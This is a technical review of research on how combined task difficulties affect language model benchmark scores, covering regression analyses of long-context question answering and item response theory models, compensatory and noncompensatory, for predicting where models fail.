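One question is which of two films, *Bichunmoo* or *Musa*, came out first. If a 100,000-token text gives the release dates in two passages of 500 tokens each, the scope is 1%. The dispersion is 9,900/99,000, or 10%, if 9,900 tokens separate the passages, and 80% if 79,200 tokens do. The depth is 2 in both cases, because the model can look up the two dates independently and then has to compare them. Asking about five films would raise the scope but leave the depth at 2.

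Dispersion depends only on the outermost pieces of evidence, so a single extra annotation can change it greatly. If the release dates are close together but an annotator also marks a passing mention of *Musa* near the end of the text, the dispersion could jump from 10% to 80%. This is a real risk in LURCH because, for sources that didn't already mark the evidence, Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted it with instructions to include even sentences that were only loosely related to the question.

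### What the regression found

Qin and colleagues asked four models each question three times and averaged the scores, some of which give partial credit. Their basic regression has no product terms:

ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = α_source + α_model + β_L *L* + β_S *S* + β_D *D* + β_R *R*

Here *y* is the expected score, and *L*, *S*, *D* and *R* are the logarithms of length, scope, dispersion and depth, measured in standard deviations. The two α terms allow for differences in average difficulty between sources and in average ability between models. Financial reports can therefore be harder than Wikipedia articles overall without distorting the estimated effect of length.

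Interactions were tested by adding one product term at a time, such as γ*LD* for length and dispersion. If γ is negative, length does more harm when dispersion is high.

| Property | Score change when the property rises | Extra loss from length when the property is high | γ, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −1.7 points | | |
| Scope | −2.1 points | −0.90 points | −0.070 |
| Dispersion | −1.1 points | −0.88 points | −0.059 |
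| Depth | −1.6 points | −0.66 points (unclear) | −0.028 (unclear) |

Within a source, a rise from the 25th to the 75th percentile in length, scope, dispersion or depth is associated with slightly lower scores, but these properties do little to predict which questions a model will fail. Knowing only a question's source reduces cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error, by 4.5% compared with always predicting the average score. Knowing all four properties, but neither the source nor the model, reduces it by 0.7%.

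The length coefficient applies to texts with the same scope. Because scope is the share of a text that is evidence, a text twice as long with the same scope contains twice as much evidence. Padding a text with irrelevant material can also double the length, but it halves the scope. Lower scope goes with higher scores, so the regression predicts a smaller loss from padding than the length coefficient alone suggests.

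### Length and scattered evidence

Going from a fairly short text to a fairly long one lowers the score by 1.1 points when the evidence is concentrated and by 2.0 points when it is dispersed. The logistic curve alone would account for only 0.1 points of this 0.9-point difference, so most of the interaction remains on the logit scale. Accumulated errors don't explain it either, because at LURCH's average score of about 85%, adding effects in logits gives nearly the same predictions as adding them on the scale that suits accumulated errors. By the usual definition, length and dispersion are slightly super-additive here.

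But the interaction between length and dispersion may come from a single factor, the distance between pieces of evidence. Lengthening a text from 50,000 to 200,000 tokens increases that distance from about 5,000 to 20,000 tokens if the dispersion is 10%, and from about 40,000 to 160,000 if it is 80%. If models do worse in proportion to the distance, length will seem to matter more for dispersed evidence. The same argument applies to length and scope, which together determine the amount of evidence. Qin and colleagues checked that case by replacing scope with the number of evidence tokens. The interaction kept its direction, so the amount of evidence is probably not the whole explanation. A similar check for dispersion would replace it with the distance in tokens.

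The results for Gemini 3.8 Flash suggest that some confounding remains. When the evidence was concentrated, its scores were 0.6 points higher on longer texts, and it also did better on questions with a larger scope. The questions about longer texts were probably easier in some way that the regression doesn't capture, since extra text is unlikely to have helped the model.

The evidence on length and depth is inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval for γ runs from −0.068 to 0.012, which includes both zero and the estimate for dispersion. The study therefore gives no good reason to think depth behaves differently from dispersion.

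### Three moderate difficulties at once

The paper's claim that difficulty "compounds" rests on 164 questions that were above their source's median on scope, dispersion and depth, but not in the top tenth on any of the three. Models scored 5.4 points below average on these questions. They scored 2.8 points below average on the 345 questions that were in the top tenth on one property and at or below the median on the other two.

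The difference between the two groups is 2.6 points, with a standard error of about 2.5, so it could easily be chance. The comparison with the additive regression, which was fitted without the questions it was predicting, is more useful. The regression accounts for about 4 of the 5.4 points. On the questions with three moderately high properties, the models scored 1.5 points lower than it predicted, with an interval from 5.7 points lower to 2.6 points higher. On the questions with one extreme property, they scored 2.3 points lower than predicted. The regression therefore overestimates scores at least as much when one property is extreme as when three are moderately high.

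These results fit an additive combination of the three properties, but they don't exclude an extra penalty of a few points. In another check, Qin and colleagues added a term for the 357 questions above the median on all three properties, including those with extreme values. The estimated extra loss ranged from 1.8 to 4.6 points across the four models, and every interval included zero. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because all four answered the same questions.

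### An interaction that depends on one source

The lowest scores in LURCH were on questions with both high depth and high dispersion. The table shows how far scores were above or below average, where "low" and "high" mean the bottom and top thirds within each source:

| | Low depth | High depth |
|---|---|---|
| Low dispersion, all sources | +2.0 | +3.0 |
| High dispersion, all sources | −1.2 | −8.0 |
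| Low dispersion, without SciTrek | +1.8 | +2.9 |
| High dispersion, without SciTrek | −1.5 | −2.3 |

In the first two rows, depth does not lower scores when the evidence is concentrated but lowers them by about 7 points when it is dispersed. This apparently strong interaction depends largely on one source, SciTrek, whose questions require counting, sorting and comparing information across scientific articles. When Qin and colleagues removed SciTrek, the drop for dispersed evidence shrank to 0.8 points. Removing any other single source left it at about 7 points or more.

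One reason is that the sources are unevenly mixed. SciTrek supplies 62% of the deep questions with dispersed evidence but only 22% of those with concentrated evidence, so comparing the two groups partly compares SciTrek with the other sources. The regression's source terms don't solve this, because they account for any difference in average difficulty between SciTrek and the other sources but not for any difference in the effect of depth.

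The mix of sources can't fully explain the pattern, which also appears within SciTrek. There, deep questions score 12.6 points lower than shallow ones when the evidence is dispersed, but no lower when it is concentrated. The comparison for concentrated evidence includes only 27 deep questions, so its standard error is probably 4 to 6 points. The interaction may be real for tasks that aggregate information across many articles, or SciTrek's deep, dispersed questions may share some other difficulty, such as long lists to sort. Qin and colleagues treat the interaction as a pattern for further study.

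SciTrek also shows why a large number of questions can give false confidence. LURCH's standard errors account for the four models answering the same questions, but they treat questions from the same source as independent. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) estimated how large this effect can be in a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment. Its 6,690 questions come from only 118 expert-written rules, and questions from the same rule are so similar that the effective sample size is about 130. The true standard errors are therefore about seven times as large as those calculated without accounting for the rules. Nobody has published such a figure for LURCH's sources, and the problem there may be much milder. Still, LURCH's intervals describe new questions from the same 17 sources better than questions from an 18th.

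### Why CogniLoad and LURCH disagree

Kaiser and colleagues found that the effects of difficulty and length were super-additive in 17 of 22 models, but Qin and colleagues found no clear interaction between depth and length. Several differences between the studies could explain why their results differ.

The most important difference may be what counts as length. In CogniLoad, each additional statement is another update to check, so accumulated errors alone could make length and difficulty compound. In LURCH, the median question depends on 0.66% of the text, so the model can skip most additional text. The Prolog study that varied irrelevant rules also found that the effects of depth and text length were roughly additive in logits. Length may therefore compound with depth only when the extra text adds steps.

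The range of difficulty also differs. In CogniLoad, Qwen3-32B's fitted accuracy runs from 92% down to 4%. In LURCH, models averaged 88% on questions with no property above the median and 76% on questions with three moderately high properties. Question selection partly explains LURCH's narrower range. Where the researchers had to find the evidence themselves, they kept a question only if Gemini 3.7 Flash answered it correctly from the evidence alone in all three attempts. This filter is sensible quality control, but it removes the questions with the hardest reasoning.

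Measurement error probably makes the estimated effect of depth too small. CogniLoad's generator sets difficulty exactly, whereas LURCH's depths come from a model that read the question, the answer and the evidence and wrote out a derivation. A second model did the same, and the two agreed on the depth of 65.6% of the questions, with a rank correlation of 0.48. If both make random errors of similar size, about half of the variation in measured depth is noise, and the true loss per doubling of depth would be about twice the estimate. The same correction would double both the estimated interaction between depth and length and its uncertainty, so that result would still be unclear.

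Some of the disagreement may come from the vagueness of "depth". Two people compared the derivations for 20 questions to which the models had assigned different depths. One found both derivations acceptable for 18 of the questions.

The interval for γ makes a very large interaction between length and measured depth unlikely within the range the study covers, unless errors in measuring depth are hiding it. Raising both properties from one standard deviation below average to one above would add at most about 0.27 logits to their separate effects, or 3 to 4 points at LURCH's average score. Low statistical power is a bigger problem for combinations of three properties, where the groups are small.

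The studies also tested different models, and the two strongest in CogniLoad showed no detectable interaction. LURCH weakly supports the idea that interactions fade as models improve. Of its four models, only the smallest, Qwen3.5-4B, had an interaction between length and depth whose interval excluded zero. But this interaction was measured in percentage points, without a correction for testing several models. A model with lower scores is also on a steeper part of the logistic curve, where the same change in log-odds moves the score by more percentage points.

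Finally, the two studies may have measured interactions on different scales. Their findings are therefore compatible. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could change only the text surrounding LURCH's questions, as Qin and colleagues suggest, and then separately add reasoning steps.

### Messiness and task length

METR's time horizons describe a task only by how long it takes a person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) also examined other features of the tasks. Two contractors and a researcher rated about a hundred tasks on 16 yes-or-no "messiness" factors, such as whether the agent can make an irreversible mistake, whether the environment changes while it works, and whether it has no ready-made way to check its answer. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8,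 whereas Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

One study predicted each task's success rate from its length, subtracted the prediction from the actual rate, and compared the difference with the number of "messiness" factors in the task. Each additional factor was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. An agent's success rate would therefore be about 32 points lower on a task with five factors than on an equally long task with one.

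This estimate could be too low or too high. Messy tasks tend to be longer, and subtracting the prediction from length first attributes their shared effect to length. If the correlation between messiness and length were 0.5, for example, this would understate the effect of messiness by a quarter. But Kwa and colleagues chose factors that they expected to cause trouble for current agents. They acknowledge that this may exaggerate the effect and make the score less useful for much older or newer models.

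They also divided the tasks by length and messiness and found that agents were not improving more slowly on messy ones. On tasks of under an hour, success rose by 40 points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half. But neither this comparison nor the 8-point estimate tests whether messiness lowers success more on longer tasks. That would require a term for the product of length and messiness, and there were very few short, messy tasks from which to estimate it. METR acknowledged in a January 2026 note that the full suite of about 170 tasks is too small for some analyses of subsets.

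Adding up the factors also assumes that each does equal harm and that they don't interact. An irreversible mistake may be much more dangerous when the agent can't check its work, but the score counts these as two factors like any other two. The 16 factors form 120 pairs, more than the number of tasks rated.

In a small experiment, Kwa and colleagues deliberately made one task messier. The agent had to find a fact in a folder of research papers. The messier version gave the files and folders meaningless names and no longer said which report contained the answer. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 had often searched for the exact term "AR report", found nothing because the file used a slightly different name, and guessed. Without that hint, it searched more widely. It improved because the change happened to remove a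 clue that misled it but helped people, not because the task was messier.

### Complexity measures that point the wrong way

Software engineers have standard measures of how complicated a program is, and one might expect these to predict where models fail. Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, tested this by asking four reasoning models to work out what 427 short Python programs would do with given inputs. They then compared the programs on which models failed with those on which they succeeded:

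| Measure | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 11.7 | 10.6 |
| Cyclomatic complexity (number of separate paths through the code) | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Halstead difficulty (based on the operators and variables used) | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Maintainability index (higher means easier to maintain) | 73.0 | 68.2 |

The programs that models failed on had fewer branches, lower difficulty scores and more maintainable code. These three differences were statistically significant, but in the opposite direction from what would be expected. The difference in program length was not statistically significant.

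Abdollahi and colleagues conclude that models may struggle unexpectedly with seemingly straightforward code. A simpler explanation is that these measures describe how hard the code is to read and maintain, whereas the models had to work out what happens when it runs. For example, a loop with a single branch is easy to read but may repeat a hundred times. One failure involved a program that called a standard function to compute an MD5 hash, which takes one line of code but an enormous amount of arithmetic by hand. Computation errors were by far the most common type of failure. The comparison also covers only one measure at a time, so the simpler programs may have had harder inputs.

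The inputs affected how often the models failed. Each program came with five ordinary inputs and five valid but extreme ones, such as very long strings or very large numbers. The models failed on 5.9% of the ordinary inputs and 10.8% of the extreme ones. The code was identical in both cases, so no measure based on the code alone could have predicted the difference.

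## Item response models of combined demands

Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, uses a table of which test takers got which questions right to estimate an ability for each test taker and a difficulty for each question. In AI evaluation, the test takers are language models. A regression on length or depth, by contrast, starts from measured properties of the questions.

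The simplest version is the Rasch model:

P = σ(θ − *b*)

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts a logit into a probability. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance at difficulty 2. Under this formula, the order of questions from easiest to hardest is the same for every model, and a model with higher ability has a better chance on every question.

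The two-parameter model adds a *discrimination* *a* for each question, which sets how sharply success rises with ability:

P = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

Suppose two questions both have a difficulty of 0, but their discriminations are 2 and 0.5. A model with an ability of 1 succeeds on them 88% and 62% of the time, and a model with an ability of −1 succeeds 12% and 38% of the time, so the first question is easier for the stronger model and harder for the weaker one. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that the ranking of the models by their chance of success still can't change from question to question. It relaxes this restriction by placing models and questions as points in a shared space and letting the distance between them affect the chance of success.

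### What a single difficulty leaves out

Item response models are good at estimating a new test taker's ability from questions that have already been fitted. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) fits the two-parameter model to a set of language models, then uses the fitted questions to estimate the ability of a language model outside that set. Adaptive tests, such as the one Liu and colleagues gave to their twelve models, also rely on this.

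Predicting combined failures means predicting how a known model will do on a new question. An item response model can't estimate that question's difficulty until some language models have answered it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RIDE*, needed difficulty estimates for new questions when they trained a model to rewrite mathematics problems into harder ones. They had 35 language models answer 2,000 problems, fitted a Rasch model to the answers, and tried to predict the resulting difficulties from the text of the problems. The typical error was more than one logit. Predicting which of two problems was harder worked better, scoring about 72% on a measure where chance is 50%.

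A fitted difficulty also doesn't identify what made a problem harder, which someone needs to know to fix the failure. More than 60% of the rewritten problems combined at least two kinds of change, such as extra steps and distracting information. If such a problem is one logit harder than the original, the increase may come from the extra steps alone, the distraction alone, or the combination.

For the same reason, giving each question its own difficulty hides any interaction. The Rasch model can match whatever scores models get on the long cluttered puzzles by giving those puzzles a suitable *b*. The evidence of compounding is then in the difficulties, and finding it requires a second model that relates them to the features of the questions.

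### Difficulty as a weighted sum

The linear logistic test model does this. Fischer describes it as a Rasch model with linear constraints on the difficulties, which grew out of the idea that a question is as hard as the mental operations it requires. The lecture notes *Rasch Models* give the formula:

*bᵢ* = Σⱼ *wᵢⱼ* ηⱼ

The weight *wᵢⱼ* is the amount of feature *j* in question *i*, and the experimenter sets it in advance. Fitting the model to the data gives ηⱼ, the difficulty that one unit of the feature adds. If *w* counts inference steps, that feature adds 3ηⱼ to the difficulty of a three-step question.

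For the hypothetical puzzles that a model solves 95% of the time when they are easy and 85% of the time when they are either long or cluttered, setting the model's ability to zero gives

*b* = −2.94 + 1.21 *L* + 1.21 *C* + η *LC*

where *L* and *C* are 1 for long and cluttered puzzles and 0 otherwise. Compounding enters through the last term, which treats "long and cluttered" as a feature in its own right. With η at zero, the long cluttered puzzles have a difficulty of −0.52 and the model solves 63% of them. If it solves only half, η is about 0.5. This is the product term of a factorial regression with the sign reversed, since it now adds to difficulty instead of subtracting from performance.

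Unlike the Rasch model, this model can predict the difficulty of a question that nobody has answered, provided that someone can state the question's features. But it requires two strong assumptions. One is that questions with the same features are equally hard, which isn't true of real puzzles. Adding a remainder for each question solves this for questions already answered, but a new question's remainder is unknown, which limits how accurately the model can predict its difficulty.

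The other assumption is that each feature has the same weight for every model. A model with an ability of 1 would solve 82% of the long cluttered puzzles instead of 63%, but it would have the same η. In CogniLoad, difficulty and length were super-additive in most models but not all. A single η would average over that difference, so Kaiser and colleagues were right to fit each model separately. A compromise is to let each model's weights vary around a common average, which helps when there are few answers per model.

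Generators supply the features for artificial puzzles. For ordinary questions, one option is to rate how much each question demands of various abilities, using scales such as ADeLe from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025).

### Two ways of combining abilities

So far each model has had a single ability. If a task needs two, such as finding the relevant clauses and reasoning from them, there are two standard ways to combine them. In a *compensatory* model the abilities add up before the conversion to a probability, so strength in one makes up for weakness in the other:

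P = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − *b*)

In a *noncompensatory* model the task has a separate difficulty for each ability. Success requires meeting every demand, and the probabilities multiply:

P = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂)

Suppose a model has abilities of 3 and −1 and all the difficulties are zero. The compensatory form gives a success probability of σ(2), or 88%, while the noncompensatory form gives 95% × 27%, or about 26%. Raising the stronger ability from 3 to 6 increases the compensatory probability to 99%, but the noncompensatory probability can't exceed the 27% that comes from the weaker ability. Two abilities of 1 also add up to 2, so the compensatory form again gives 88%, while the noncompensatory form gives 53%.

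Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi (2025), in *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT*, use the equation *x*/5 + 3/10 = 2*x* as an example of a noncompensatory task, because a student who knows only fractions or only algebra cannot solve it. Many tasks for language models look similar, since perfect deduction from the wrong clause still gives the wrong answer. But a model that is poor at ignoring irrelevant text could plausibly compensate if it is good at checking its answer.

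If each factor burdens a different ability, the noncompensatory form implies that two difficulties together do less harm than the sum of their separate effects. Say length lowers the first probability and clutter lowers the second. With the same 95% and 85% as before, the model should solve 76% of the long cluttered puzzles, compared with 75% if the losses add up in percentage points and 63% if they add up in logits. The combined loss is smaller than additive on both scales whatever the numbers, as long as each factor lowers only one of the two probabilities.

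The super-additive effects in CogniLoad therefore don't support the idea that difficulty and length strain separate abilities, both of which a model needs. If Kaiser and colleagues measured the effects in logits, the results are evidence against that idea. The effects fit better with factors that affect the same step, as when difficulty raises the chance of a mistake on each statement and length adds statements.

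### The shape of a failure region

The two forms also predict different failure regions for a model as the two demands of a task vary. In the compensatory form, the probability of success falls below 50% when the sum of the demands exceeds the sum of the model's abilities. The boundary is a straight line, and every increase in one demand lowers the limit for the other. In the noncompensatory form, each demand has its own limit, and the limits barely affect each other until both demands are near them. The region of success is a rectangle with a rounded corner.

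Tests that raise one factor at a time can't tell these maps apart. The table compares σ(4 − *b*₁ − *b*₂) with σ(4 − *b*₁) × σ(4 − *b*₂):

| Demands (*b*₁, *b*₂) | Compensatory | Noncompensatory |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 98% | 96% |
| 4, 0 | 50% | 49% |
| 6, 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 2, 2 | 50% | 78% |
| 3, 3 | 12% | 53% |

An evaluator who varied only the first demand would see almost the same curve in both cases. But with both demands at 3, well inside each separate limit, the model succeeds 12% of the time on the compensatory map and 53% on the other. The compensatory form therefore predicts more failures on tasks that are moderately hard in several ways. Under that form, part of the model's success on each one-factor test comes from the other demands being low, and that help disappears when several demands rise together.

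If the noncompensatory form were right, thresholds from one-factor tests would be nearly enough to predict where a model succeeds on combined demands. With two demands, a model succeeds at least half the time if each demand is 0.88 logits below the matching ability. The necessary margin rises to 1.9 logits with five demands and 2.5 with nine, the number of dimensions that Patil and colleagues varied one at a time. Because the margin grows slowly, an evaluator could certify a large region without testing any combinations.

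CogniLoad's grid could help decide between compensatory and noncompensatory models. The published regression is compensatory, so the length limit it gives for Qwen3-32B falls steadily as difficulty rises. A noncompensatory model would keep the limit nearly constant until difficulty approached its own threshold. Fitting both models to some of the grid's cells and comparing their predictions on the rest would test this directly.

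### A test on planning problems

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, fitted both forms to language models' answers on ACPBench Hard. This benchmark contains 1,040 questions about small artificial worlds, such as one where trucks and planes deliver parcels. The questions are of eight kinds, with 130 of each. Some kinds concern a single step, such as which actions are possible now, while others concern all reachable states, such as whether a given fact can ever become true.

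The comparison used nine open-weight models under three conditions: answering directly, reasoning step by step, and working as an agent that keeps notes in files. Each of the 27 combinations of model and condition counted as a test taker. Huang and colleagues modeled each question's difficulty as the average for its kind plus a remainder. This is a simple linear logistic test model with eight features. They then varied the number of abilities and how those abilities combine.

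| Abilities | Form | Held-out error | Held-out accuracy | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.357 | 84.7% | 21,245 | 21,460 |
| 2 | Compensatory | 0.353 | 84.7% | 23,033 | 23,462 |
| 2 | Noncompensatory | 0.325 | 86.1% | 20,978 | 21,408 |
| 3 | Noncompensatory | 0.321 | 86.2% | 22,824 | 23,468 |
| 4 | Noncompensatory | 0.319 | 86.3% | 24,773 | 25,632 |

Lower values are better on every measure except accuracy. AIC and BIC measure how badly a model fits the data and add a penalty for each parameter. The noncompensatory model with two abilities had the lowest AIC and BIC. Models with three or four abilities predicted held-out answers only marginally better, so Huang and colleagues preferred two. They conclude that planning requires both *operational reasoning* about single steps and *structural enumeration* of what is reachable, and that strength in one can't compensate for weakness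 in the other.

The comparison between the forms is much less informative than it looks, because the compensatory model that Huang and colleagues fitted can't describe anything that the one-ability model can't. Every question in it depends on the plain sum θ₁ + θ₂, which acts as a single ability. That explains why it predicts almost as well as the one-ability model and does worse once the extra parameters count against it. A fair comparison would use the compensatory model as Tamano and colleagues define it, σ(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ − *b*), which gives each question its own weights so that some questions can depend mostly on one ability and some on the other. The table shows that one ability isn't enough, but it doesn't show that the two fail to compensate for each other.

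The BIC result also depends on an unusual choice of sample size. BIC's penalty per parameter is the logarithm of the sample size, and the published figures imply a sample size of nine, presumably the nine models. If the sample size were 27, the number of test takers, BIC would favour the one-ability model by more than 1,100 points. The held-out scores, which favour two abilities, are better evidence than either criterion, because both criteria count every question's difficulty as a free parameter even though the fitting method held most difficulties close to an average. But every held-out answer came from a test taker and a question that also appeared in the training data, so the scores measure how well the model fills in missing answers, not how well it predicts answers to new questions.

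Other evidence for two abilities is more convincing. In a later analysis with more models, operational ability rose steeply with model size (a coefficient of 4.34 per unit of log size), while structural ability hardly changed (0.07). Huang and colleagues also gave Qwen3.5-27B a correct list of everything reachable. Its accuracy on questions about reachable facts rose from 57% to 70%, and its estimated structural ability rose with no clear change in its operational ability. But the list made little difference to accuracy on the other two kinds of structural question (54% to 52% and 7% to 10%), so the label "enumeration" is supported mainly by one kind of question.

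Questions that are hard on both dimensions are the most useful for testing whether strength in one ability can compensate for weakness in the other. If a question is hard on one dimension and trivial on the other, compensatory and noncompensatory models predict much the same results. Only one of the benchmark's eight kinds of question, listing every action that is currently possible, was clearly harder than average on both dimensions.

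### When the fitted form is wrong

Compensatory models are easier to fit, so analysts often use them even for tasks that plausibly need every ability. Simulations suggest that this usually does little harm on average. In 2016, DeMars generated answers from a noncompensatory model, fitted both kinds of model to them, and found very similar errors in the estimated abilities, especially when the abilities were strongly correlated. But in 2018, Buchholz and Hartig found that for test takers who were strong in one ability and weak in the other, the compensatory model substantially underestimated the stronger one.

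Tamano and colleagues attribute this to the fitted model's boundary between success and failure, which is straight where the true one is curved. A test taker with abilities of 3 and −1 is on the successful side of the straight line but the failing side of the curve. It therefore fails where the model predicts success, and the fit lowers its estimated abilities to compensate. The opposite happens to test takers with balanced abilities near the average, whose estimates are slightly too high. The standard errors of the question parameters hardly change, so they can't be used to detect that the model's form is wrong.

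A compensatory fit would therefore underestimate the deductive ability of a language model that is excellent at deduction but poor at ignoring clutter, and so predict too many failures on clean problems. It would predict too few failures on tasks with extreme clutter and easy deduction, because in such a fit the easy deduction offsets some of the difficulty of the clutter. It would also tend to predict too many failures on tasks that are moderately demanding in both ways.

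Average accuracy can hide this. If language models' abilities are strongly correlated, the two forms will fit a leaderboard about equally well. Choosing between them requires plenty of data from language models with uneven abilities. Tamano and Mochihashi (2026), in *Dynamical Non-Compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation*, cite earlier work showing that noncompensatory models need many samples and give less precise estimates even then. Twenty-seven test takers based on nine language models is very few by that standard.

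### Whose difficulty is it?

A difficulty estimated from language models describes what is hard for those models. Li and colleagues compared their Rasch difficulties with the problems' supplied difficulty ratings, which follow a standard for mathematics competitions, and found a rank correlation of only 0.34. The share of models that got a problem wrong correlated equally well with the ratings, so the low correlation isn't specific to IRT.

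The true agreement between the ratings and the fitted difficulties is probably higher. The 2,000 problems came from a collection of hard ones, and a narrow range of difficulty lowers any correlation, as does noise in either measure. The ratings may not be direct human judgements, since Li and colleagues note that researchers now have language models apply the same standard. But even a correlation twice as high would leave more than half of the variation in the ranks unexplained.

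School tests provide similar evidence. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) tested 18 language models in three subjects, partly to see whether questions that are hard for students are also hard for the models. None of the models was reliable enough to replace students in trials of new questions. An evaluator who uses human ratings or completion times to predict where models fail should therefore expect some of the predictions to be wrong, even if the general trend is right.

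Models also differ in how often they notice a flawed premise. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 questions in which numbers obscure an impossible or self-defeating premise, and fitted a Rasch model to the responses. In the title example, a user who lives 50 metres from a car wash asks whether to walk or drive there, and models recommend walking because it is close. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, noticed the problem and rejected the premise 55% of the time, and the worst, MiniMax-M2.7, did so 9% of the time. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately kept questions that had made a strong model fail.

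Wu and colleagues measured whether models fail on the same questions. For each pair of models, they divided the number of questions both failed by the number that at least one failed. This overlap was highest among the weaker open-weight models, and Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest overlap with every other model. Wu and colleagues conclude that weak models converge on shared failures and that Claude Opus 4.7's failures are distinctive.

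This measure, however, rises with the failure rate. If two models fail independently, their overlap is 82% when each fails 90% of the questions and 33% when each fails half. The model with the fewest failures would therefore appear least similar to every other model even if all the failures were random. Comparing each overlap with the value expected from the two failure rates would show how much of the pattern those rates don't explain.

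The scores by type of question are better evidence that AI models have different weaknesses. On questions where a tool lacks a necessary property, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, GPT-5.5 avoided the trap 53% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 only 30%. On questions that offer a lookalike, such as paying with a photograph of banknotes, Claude Opus 4.7 led 63% to 46%. Neither a Rasch model nor a two-parameter model can produce this reversal, because both rank the AI models in the same order on every question. No change of scale would remove the reversal either. A single list of difficulties would therefore mispredict these two models' scores on both types of question, in opposite directions.

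### Few test takers, and related ones

These studies test between 12 and 35 models, while school tests may have thousands of test takers. In a Rasch model without other information, the standard error of a question's difficulty is at least 2/√*N* logits for *N* test takers, which is 0.58 for 12 models and 0.34 for 35. For comparison, the effect of length in the puzzle example is 1.21 logits.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, tested how well an item response model can be estimated from 17 LLMs. They had the LLMs grade students' answers, treated each answer as a test question, and simulated new data from the fitted item response model. Refitting to the simulated data recovered the LLMs' abilities almost perfectly (correlations of 0.999 and 0.998 in two datasets) and the answers' difficulties fairly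 well (a correlation of 0.90, with a typical error of 0.5 logits). When they randomly split the LLMs into two halves and fitted the real data from each half separately, the two sets of difficulty estimates correlated at 0.79.

Simpler models and stronger assumptions help. *CalibratedRubric* (2026), which applies IRT to the rubrics that language models use for grading, adds mild prior assumptions about the parameters, compares the one- and two-parameter models, and reports intervals instead of single estimates. On the RIDE data, the two-parameter model with a vague prior predicted held-out answers clearly worse than the Rasch model (85.2 against 89.8 on a scale where 50 is chance). With a prior that pulled the parameters towards a common average, it did slightly better than the Rasch model (90.4 against 90.0).

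Li and colleagues also added 400 simulated test takers to the 35 real models. This can smooth the estimates, but it can't add information about the problems, and it can mislead. In a Rasch model with complete data, a problem's fitted difficulty depends only on how many test takers solved it. Li and colleagues describe two problems that were each solved by 13 of the 35 models but have fitted difficulties of 0.60 and 0.78. They attribute the difference to which models solved each problem, but it must come from the simulated test takers or from approximations in the fitting.

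None of these remedies makes the models less related. Many share training data, and some are different sizes of the same model. *CalibratedRubric* warns that shared training can produce correlated errors, which make agreement look more meaningful than it is. Cong and colleagues assumed in their simulation that the only correlations were between answers to the same question, and related models probably appeared in both of their random halves. Fitting the difficulties on some model families and testing them on another would be a harder test and more relevant to predicting how a new model will fail.

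The small number of test takers is less of a problem for studying compounding than these figures suggest. The weight of a feature such as length is estimated from all the questions that have it, so random errors in individual difficulties largely cancel. But the effect of a weakness shared by the whole pool of models doesn't cancel, however many questions there are.

### Questions that depend on each other

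IRT also assumes *local independence*, which means that once the model has accounted for ability and difficulty, success on one question should not help predict success on another. Questions about the same document or from the same template can easily violate this assumption. The usual check is Yen's Q3, the correlation between two questions' residuals, which are the differences between the actual results and the model's predictions.

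*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) ran this check on several common benchmarks and concludes that any dependence is confined to a small subset of item pairs. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, the average Q3 was 0.004, and 1% of pairs exceeded 0.20. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 0.2% of pairs exceeded 0.20.

Even when only a small share of question pairs are related, a large share of questions can be affected. If 1,000 questions came from 100 templates with ten questions each, every question would be closely related to nine others, but only 0.9% of all pairs would share a template. Such grouping can be serious, as in the maintenance questions of De Silva and colleagues, which all came from a small number of rules.

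When the groups are known, the model can include them. Cong and colleagues added a *testlet* term, which lets each model be better or worse than expected on all the answers to a particular question:

P = σ(θᵢ − *bⱼ* + *u*ᵢ,ₜ₍ⱼ₎)

Here *t*(*j*) is the group that item *j* belongs to, and *u* is model *i*'s deviation on that group. This correction is sensible when the grouping is a nuisance, but in a study of combined difficulty it may remove the effect being studied. Suppose some models do unexpectedly badly on all the long, cluttered puzzles. In a Rasch model this shows up as dependence between those puzzles, and a testlet term for each cell would absorb it. But the dependence is a sign that the combination of length and clutter makes a demand that the Rasch model leaves out. Researchers who find high Q3 values should check whether the items involved share a combination of features before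 correcting for the dependence.

### When the models change

Difficulties estimated from this year's models may not apply to next year's. Li and colleagues tested the stability of their estimates by adding five models to the original 35 and refitting. The ranking of the problems hardly changed (rank correlation 1.00). This suggests that the estimates don't depend much on the exact choice of test takers, but it is weak evidence that they will hold for later models, because the original models still dominated the fit. If the refit included the 400 simulated test takers, the five new models made up only about 1% of the total. Estimating the difficulties separately from older and newer models would be a better test.

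Tamano and Mochihashi's noncompensatory model for human learners lets each ability change over time, so it can track a student who improves at fractions but not at algebra. It could track successive versions of a language model in the same way. But it assumes that each question's difficulty stays the same, which fails if a question leaks into the training data or if a new version can run code.

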